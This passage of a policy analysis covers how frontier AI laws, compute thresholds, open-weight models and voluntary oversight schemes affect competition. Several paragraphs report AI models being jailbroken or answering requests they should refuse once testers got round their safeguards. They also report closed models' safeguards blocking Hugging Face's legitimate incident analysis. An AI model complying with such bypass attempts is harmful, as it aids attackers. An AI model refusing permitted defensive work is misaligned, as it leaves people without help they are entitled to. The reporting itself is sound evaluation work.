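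California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. Such fines would worry a company that has just passed the size threshold much more than a market leader. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with global revenue, under which it would itself face larger fines than these states allow.

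### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

A fixed computing threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies covered will grow more slowly, because one developer may release several of these models.

Suppose a training run of $10^{26}$ operations costs $100 million now and the price of computing halves every two years. In four years the run would cost $25 million, which many startups could raise. In the three American states, the revenue test resolves most of this objection, because a startup that did such a run would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

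The objection is stronger in Europe, where there is no revenue test. On the same assumptions, a model at the EU's threshold would cost $2.5 million to train after four years, so even a very small company could become subject to the rules for systemic risk. To avoid them, it would have to pay to argue to the Commission that its model does not pose such a risk, or wait for the Commission to use its power to raise the threshold.

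SB 1047 dealt with falling prices differently. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if it passed both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. Once a run of $10^{26}$ operations cost less than $100 million, a developer could have trained a model at that scale without falling under the bill. This would have protected challengers well, but it would also have exempted dangerous models once they became cheap to build.

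Better algorithms have the opposite effect from cheaper chips. If a developer can get the same capability from half the computing, a model that once needed $1.5\times10^{26}$ operations needs only $7.5\times10^{25}$ and falls below the threshold in the American state laws. This helps a challenger with good researchers and little money, but it also makes the threshold a worse measure of danger.

Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. At 3 per cent a year, $500 million in ten years would buy what about $372 million buys today. The state laws do not adjust the figure automatically, but Anthropic's framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation.

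### Modified models and contracts

Many small companies adapt a large developer's model instead of training their own. If a law treated every adapted model as new, these companies could face duties meant for the original developer. SB 1047 limited that risk by setting a separate $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A startup that spent $1 million fine-tuning a covered model would have remained below that threshold.

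New York's original law also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The threshold for these models was only $5 million in computing costs. But a developer was covered only if it had also spent more than $100 million on frontier training overall, so an ordinary startup with one distilled model would have been exempt. The amended law has no separate rule for distillation.

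The current state laws are less clear about a small company that fine-tunes a very large model. They count the computing from the original training run as well as from later changes. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a startup need not count what someone else used. Illinois's definition omits those words, so the point is slightly more open to dispute there. Even if a startup lost that dispute, it would have only the lighter duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

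The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Few small companies come close to that. The EU AI Act also requires providers to give technical information to the businesses that build on their models, which should save those businesses some work.

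Contracts could pass compliance burdens on to smaller companies even where the law does not. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident in New York has good reason to make its customers report problems quickly, and a small customer may be unable to refuse. A bank might also ask all its AI suppliers for an audit like the one Illinois requires. A small developer would then have to pay for an audit it isn't legally required to have, or lose the contract.

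These costs need not be large. A clause requiring a phone call after a serious accident is cheap, and the laws define critical safety incidents so narrowly that most customers would never have one to report. An audit costs more. Some websites kept Google but dropped smaller vendors after the GDPR, which gives some reason to think AI customers might do the same. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing a short, cheap version of the audit for exempt companies to use voluntarily.

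### Who can move the line

An exemption is less valuable if the government can withdraw it once a challenger has raised money. Inside Global Tech explains that SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million threshold for training costs. This supports thezvi's assurance that developers spending less than $100 million on training would stay exempt unless the legislature passed another law.

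Under SB 53, the legislature makes the final decision on definitions. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider advice from industry, academics and the open-source community, and whether a company could tell before training that it would be covered. It must also align the definitions with any federal ones, as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted Anthropic's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, California might therefore lower its own.

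The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These powers let it respond to a dangerous small model but also make the exemption less certain. Anthropic wants an agency to review its thresholds at least once a year, with limits on the agency's discretion.

Lawmakers in California and New York raised the threshold while negotiating the laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly reports that California lawmakers increased SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the bill covered.

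Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The 2026 amendment replaced the test based on computing costs with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes how the earlier bill would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law contains no such ban.

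Raising the revenue threshold exempted more challengers, while lowering penalties and removing the audits and the release ban made the laws cheaper for the leading developers. Neither state adopted the strict rules that those developers may have wanted as a barrier to entry.

The exemptions may not last. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature warned that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The main duties can also grow while the threshold stays the same. Illinois brought back the independent audits that California had dropped, and New York's regulator can consider extra reporting requirements. Each added duty makes crossing the threshold more expensive, unless a growing company can meet it with work it has already done for another state.

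### Cost estimates and early evidence

The best-known estimates of an AI law's cost concern the EU's AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021, before it had separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and that a small or medium-sized business using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

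The Commission had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable, and the think tank was arguing against the proposal. But much of the difference between their estimates for a single business depends on whether it must build a quality-management system from scratch. Neither estimate is very informative about frontier developers, because high-risk systems are mostly products for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. The $20 million in the earlier example is an assumption, and the real cost of SB 53 for a company just above the threshold could be much lower.

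The cost also depends on what a company already does. The California legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A newcomer has to write its first one, although it can read its rivals' frameworks first. An average cost for all covered companies would hide this difference.

It is still early to look for effects on market entry. In December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Companies might have changed their plans in advance, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer trained a smaller model to avoid a law or because it ran short of chips. A researcher would need to see internal budgets or an unusual cluster of models just below $10^{26}$ operations.

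From 2027, New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will make it easier to count the companies above the size threshold and see when one joins or leaves the list. The lists will not include companies that stayed below the threshold or gave up before reaching it, and those companies matter most in judging whether the rules entrench the largest developers.

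## Restrictions on open-weight models

A size threshold can spare a small developer the cost of an audit, but it can't help with a duty that no developer could perform, whatever its size or budget. A company that runs its model as a closed service can watch for misuse, ban customers, add filters or switch the model off, but a company that has published its model's weights can't do any of this with the copies other people have downloaded. A law that required every developer to monitor its users or withdraw a dangerous model would in effect forbid publishing weights. Such a law would also remove some of the cheapest competition that incumbents face, which makes this the hardest case for defenders of urgent safety rules.

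Most of the duties in the laws passed so far don't amount to a ban on open-weight models. An open developer can test its model, publish a safety framework, pay an auditor and report the accidents it hears about. California's SB 1047 came closer to a ban because it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but legislators limited that duty to copies under the developer's control.

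Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act against a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, which would be harder for open developers to satisfy than closed ones. If two companies had equally capable models that could help someone attack a power grid, the closed developer could reduce the risk with filters, identity checks and monitoring. The open developer could train its model to refuse, but users could undo that training, so the developer might have to make the model less capable. This unequal result might be justified, because the open model may be more dangerous. But raising the size threshold would only postpone the problem until an open developer grew large enough to cross it.

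### What open models do to prices and entry

Howard and Mozilla warned in 2023 that restricting open models would concentrate power. The competitive argument behind that warning is that anyone with enough chips can run a published model and sell access to it, so competition among hosts keeps the price close to the cost of running it. A closed developer can charge more only if customers think its model is worth the difference.

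The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that difference for cybersecurity work in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. The difference was larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, at $0.28. The figures use advertised prices and cover one kind of work, but a customer who only needs tasks like these done has little reason to buy the closed model. Companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

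Challengers can also build on open models. In the earlier example, training a frontier model cost $1 billion. A startup that spends $20 million adapting a published model avoids most of that expense. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave two examples on a podcast, which Benzinga reported in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines had both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on their own data.

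Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that lower margins leave the incumbent closed laboratories with less profit to reinvest, and that investors who expect lower profits will provide less money in later funding rounds. He thinks both effects are real but too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also welcomes the effects, because slower progress at the frontier gives society more time to deal with new capabilities.

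### How far behind open models are

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
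| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests. A single average can also hide large differences between skills.

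Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. In Epoch's data from spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, against 158.2 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8. In July Lambert called Moonshot's new Kimi K3 clearly the strongest open model ever released, and by October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Restrictions on the most capable open models would therefore first affect Chinese developers and the American companies that build on their work.

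### Marginal risk

The safety argument for restrictions starts from the fact that nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this fact alone doesn't justify restrictions. They asked researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as web search. For example, a chatbot's explanation of how to obtain a pathogen is little evidence of marginal risk if a search engine gives the same explanation. An analysis should identify a specific threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and only then estimate what the open model changes. It should also state its assumptions and consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. When they applied this framework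 to earlier studies of misuse, they found that the research was too thin to establish the marginal risk in most cases.

Evaluators have since collected better evidence, especially on cyberattacks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on specific cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied after the testers asked a few more times. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test. But another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in closed models from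 xAI and Google, though those companies can at least fix the weaknesses.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

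This is reassuring about K3's capability, but it doesn't measure K3's marginal risk. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do, but most attackers face those safeguards. A fairer baseline would be a closed model with its safeguards on, or the best open model already available. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in the same simulated attack, so on that measure K3 added six steps.

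Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5 per cent more effective than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the total increase is 63 per cent. A regulator worried about this would want to act on the trend rather than wait for one shocking model. But the same reasoning counts against blocking a single company. If three open models are equally good at attacking networks and the government suppresses one, attackers will use another, and customers will lose a supplier.

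By autumn the evidence was more worrying. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company worked with vetted security partners before the release.

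Delaying release is one of the few precautions that suit an open developer, and how much it harms competition depends on the length of the delay. Two weeks would add about an eighth to a four-month gap between open and closed models. A compulsory three-month review of open models alone would widen that gap to seven months. If closed models also had to wait three months, the gap would stay at four.

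Defenders also use open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The incident shows that open models can help in an emergency when closed models' safeguards get in the way, but not that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that they do, because ransomware gangs can change their methods within a week, faster than hospitals can.

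### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Governments therefore had eleven days to examine the model before publication would make any problem permanent. That deadline was a better reason for haste than those given in most arguments for urgency. But no American regulator could stop a company in Beijing from publishing its own model, and the US government could mainly affect whether American companies used it.

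On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He wrote on X that Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and said distillation was common in both countries. Lambert thought copying could explain only a small part of K3's performance, and Brookings argued that the narrow gap is hard to attribute to distillation alone.

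The copying that Kratsios alleged would be an offence whether or not Moonshot published the weights. The administration accepted this distinction between copying and publishing. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open models and ordinary distillation while threatening sanctions for covert, industrial-scale copying. Sanctions could still hurt American challengers if they applied to the published model as well as to Moonshot.

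Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the most controversial contribution. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI, and warning that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism". According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), he also guessed that the administration would realise it didn't need to ban Chinese models, because agencies could create enough doubt about the rules for regulated companies to stop using them. Ball offered this as a prediction, and Lambert describes him as personally supportive of open models, but critics saw an OpenAI strategist describing a convenient way to get rid of OpenAI's competitors.

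The prediction was realistic. Just Security lists measures that officials had floated, including warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and appearances before hostile congressional committees. A warning letter is easy for a government to send, and a company may have no formal decision to contest in court. A bank that receives one will probably choose a supplier its regulator has never questioned, which in practice means a large American company. Such a letter could favour incumbents more than a licensing requirement would, because a challenger can at least apply for a licence.

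Sacks called this use of regulatory uncertainty unacceptable. He said that labelling Chinese open models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". In a statement to Axios, reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he again accused the company of fear-mongering and regulatory capture, as he had in 2025.

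The laboratories' public positions only partly fit the accusation. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia and Meta signed it. Google and OpenAI also signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but did not explicitly oppose a ban, according to Fortune (2026). In August he warned about open models with cybersecurity skills near the state of the art.

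Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but denied that this was his goal. He asked instead for limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

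Some evidence suggests that companies say something different in private. Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. But the source is anonymous, and "or their allies" could include people the laboratories don't control. Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

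Sacks's accusation is more plausible if it is about the effects of Amodei's proposals rather than a ban, which Amodei has disavowed. Action against distillation could deter American companies from building on Chinese models, even if they had no part in the copying. A government could reduce this effect by punishing the company that did the copying and promising not to pursue people who use weights that company has already published. Compulsory tests could also exclude the most capable open models if passing depends on safeguards that users can remove. Amodei wants the tests to determine whether developers can reduce that risk, and he mentions research into training methods that might make open models safer. Until such methods work, developers of closed models will have more ways to pass the tests.

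### Race arguments for and against openness

People on both sides argued that the AI race made action urgent. The case against Chinese open models rests partly on national security. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and called those systems a serious and growing threat. Another argument, based on trade, is that China is dumping AI, selling it below cost until American competitors fail and it can raise prices.

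The comparison with dumping is imperfect because publication is irreversible. Moonshot can't raise the price of weights that customers already hold, so the irreversibility that worries safety researchers also protects buyers. But Chinese companies could stop publishing new models after their competitors had failed, and old weights lose value quickly when better models appear every few months. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also finds a contradiction in Ball's argument. If the best closed models are still much more valuable, customers will pay for them and investment will continue. Customers who switch have decided that the better model isn't worth the price.

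Supporters of openness reply that restrictions would make the United States lose the AI race to China. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that limiting access to one provider may control who can easily use a capability without controlling the capability itself. Lambert adds that a ban would leave Americans with models that refuse cybersecurity work while foreign attackers used Chinese models without such limits. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or one that an American company ran on its own servers.

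Amodei's version of the race argument gives little support to restrictions on openness. He fears most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model, perhaps in secret and for its army alone. That danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish weights. If he is right, a government that banned open models to beat China would weaken domestic challengers to its largest developers without slowing the Chinese programme it feared.

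### Who profits from open models

Most of these arguments assume that openness spreads power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West questioned this in *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They granted that open systems can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But building and running large models still takes chips, data centres, data, skilled labour and software tools, and a few large companies control much of the supply even when weights are published.

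Widder and colleagues also explained why large companies sponsor openness. Meta created PyTorch, a free tool that developers use to build AI systems. When outsiders use it, their improvements fit Meta's systems, and Meta can hire people who already know the tool. Nvidia gives away software too, but its most important programming platform, CUDA, ties developers to its chips. Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs those chips, as Axios pointed out when the company promoted the July letter. Widder and colleagues also warned that companies invoke openness to resist regulation. By that standard, Nvidia's support for open models deserves as much suspicion as Anthropic's doubts about them.

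Kimi K3's first week supports part of this argument. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it ran out of computing power. Once it published the weights, other companies could serve the model, but only if they had the hardware. This favours cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, both of which signed the letter. A challenger that relies on open weights also depends on the developer continuing to publish them. Meta was releasing its models openly in 2023, but Epoch lists Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

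Still, Widder and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that restricting open models would spread power. Without open models, Nvidia would still sell the chips and Microsoft would still own the data centres, but a startup would have to rent its model from one of a few closed developers. Open models reduce the power of companies that sell access to models but may increase that of companies that sell computing. A critic concerned about both kinds of power could support open models along with public computing or stricter antitrust enforcement.

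### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models. A developer does not have to provide the usual technical documentation if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

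Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can't claim the open-source exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences don't qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. The exemption is therefore limited to developers that let even their largest rivals use their work.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, normally those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch's estimates suggest that several leading open models stayed below this threshold, including Kimi K2.5 ($5.8\times10^{24}$), GLM-4.7 ($4.4\times10^{24}$) and DeepSeek-V3.2 ($4.2\times10^{24}$). Epoch's more speculative estimate for the closed GPT-5 is $6.6\times10^{25}$, more than ten times that for Kimi K2.5. The computing threshold has therefore favoured efficient open challengers, even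 though their models were only months behind the leading closed models.

Kimi K3 may have crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot trained it to compete with the most advanced models. If the European Commission designates a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after its weights are published, it can impose duties on the developer, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

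## Voluntary agreements, outside evaluators and industry-run oversight

A voluntary agreement doesn't bind companies that stay out of it, so it can't raise a challenger's compliance costs. It could still entrench incumbents by giving them advantages that challengers lack. A company that signs will meet officials often and may hear about their plans early. Its engineers help decide which safety tests count, and they will probably propose tests that their own models have already passed. The company can also tell a cautious customer, such as a bank, that the government has looked at its models, which may win it business over a startup whose models the government hasn't looked at.

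Signatories can also use the agreement to argue against binding law, by telling legislators that the industry already does what a bill would require. Whether this entrenches them depends on which developers the bill covers. If it applies to every developer, defeating it also spares smaller competitors. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, so defeating a bill like that helps only them.

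In return, the companies let outsiders see unreleased models and internal records, and they risk embarrassing results and late releases. A late release can cost a company a lot of money. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order meant to let the government examine powerful models before their public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a leaked draft allowed 90 days for the review and the signed order only 30, after industry figures including David Sacks objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed version, according to Fortune (2026). The hypothetical large company in the licensing example brings in $400 million a month from its new model, so releasing it 60 days earlier would be worth about $800 million.

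### Three agreements without a statute

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | US government testing agreements, 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then nine more companies by July 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Absent | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | All other developers at first | Microsoft, Amazon, all startups, all foreign developers |
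| Published | The promises, and whatever each company chose to report | Summaries of test results | A one-page text |
| Enforceable | Nothing directly, though lying about compliance could count as deceiving consumers | Nothing, since companies took part by choice | Nothing directly |

In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, guard unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. President Biden could announce these promises within months of GPT-4's release because Congress didn't have to vote on them. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could sign and take on little extra work.

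Inflection, a startup founded in 2022, was in the first group. The White House invitation did little to protect its position, as Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. The commitments also held off binding rules for only three months, until Biden's executive order made reporting test results mandatory.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues later used the companies' public disclosures to score all 16 signatories. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, so a zero doesn't prove that it did nothing. But customers couldn't tell which companies had kept their word, and all of them could call themselves signatories.

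The testing agreements produced more evidence. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, test their models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their first joint test, which examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks set at a non-expert level and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, except in some cases where the testers gave it specialised tools. When testers tried to get round its safeguards, it answered requests it should have refused.

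Anthropic got useful help in exchange for letting the US and UK governments test its systems. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* praises the governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and describes how their feedback improves the company's defences. A startup without such an agreement would have to hire those experts itself, and might not find them. The institutes also test challengers' models, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, but a developer gains much more from a test if it receives the results in time to fix the model before release.

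The institutes could reduce this advantage by publishing their methods and reserving some testing time for small developers. AI Now's complaint that Anthropic and Scale AI helped with many of the institutes' standards would be harder to address, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work at frontier developers or depend on them for access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, lists four layers of control that a company should have: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members responsible for the whole system. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’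 accord* confirms that it has no legal force. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, so the lack of their signatures is little evidence that they were excluded.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree on at these meetings, but safety standards can favour the companies that write them even if nobody discusses prices. The accord also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Congress did that, challengers would have to follow standards drafted at meetings they didn't attend. This is the most likely way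 for the accord to entrench anyone. A developer with 30 employees could hire an outside auditor, but it might struggle to staff a separate internal team or find independent directors for a committee.

### Embedded evaluators

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He suggested METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) for the role, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI. He compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

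Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs them with the threat of enormous fines. Without that, he expected something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, noting that he kept seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000. He argued that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply to Anthropic, while one who earned as much as Anthropic's staff would depend for that salary on people deeply invested in the company. Karpf also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR lacks real independence and enough staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

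#### Money and personal ties

METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that donations pay for most of its work. The companies do give it large amounts of free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

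Donors, not Anthropic, therefore pay METR's evaluators, but Karpf's worry about funders with a stake in the company remains. His point about the pay gap also still applies, because a donor-funded charity will find it hard to match $400,000 for a junior job, and an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable. Barring evaluators from taking a job there for a year or two after an assignment would weaken that incentive, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

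The personal and financial ties are closer than METR's statement about company money suggests. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to that centre. Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was then one of the foundation's chief executives. The incomplete list of supporters on METR's page doesn't include Open Philanthropy, but it does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt also took part, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time.

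None of this shows that METR has been lenient with Anthropic. The same few donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety, so almost any experienced evaluator would have a similar connection. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. A useful disclosure for an embedded team would cover donors' shares in the company as well as the evaluators' own.

#### Staff

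In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. He also said that six people with an employee's access each receive as many documents as an employee does, and would spend most of their time keeping up.

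METR would struggle to send many more. Its website lists 27 technical staff, so at six per company it could cover four developers and have three people left for everything else. The labs and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent a small developer from sharing an evaluator with a large one.

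This shortage matters more for challengers than Karpf's question about salaries. If customers or legislators come to expect an embedded team, companies that secured one in 2026 will already have it, while a company that reaches the frontier in 2028 may have to wait or accept a little-known evaluator. A well-funded challenger could afford the team. Six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, or 2.4 per cent of revenue for a startup with sales of $100 million.

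#### Revocable access

Gyges's complaint about revocable access has the most evidence. METR once had to correct people who thought it formally oversaw the laboratories. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had only tried out informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and that it wanted formal arrangements but didn't yet have them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave up the right to approve the final text, but any of them could withdraw without public notice until it agreed to the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

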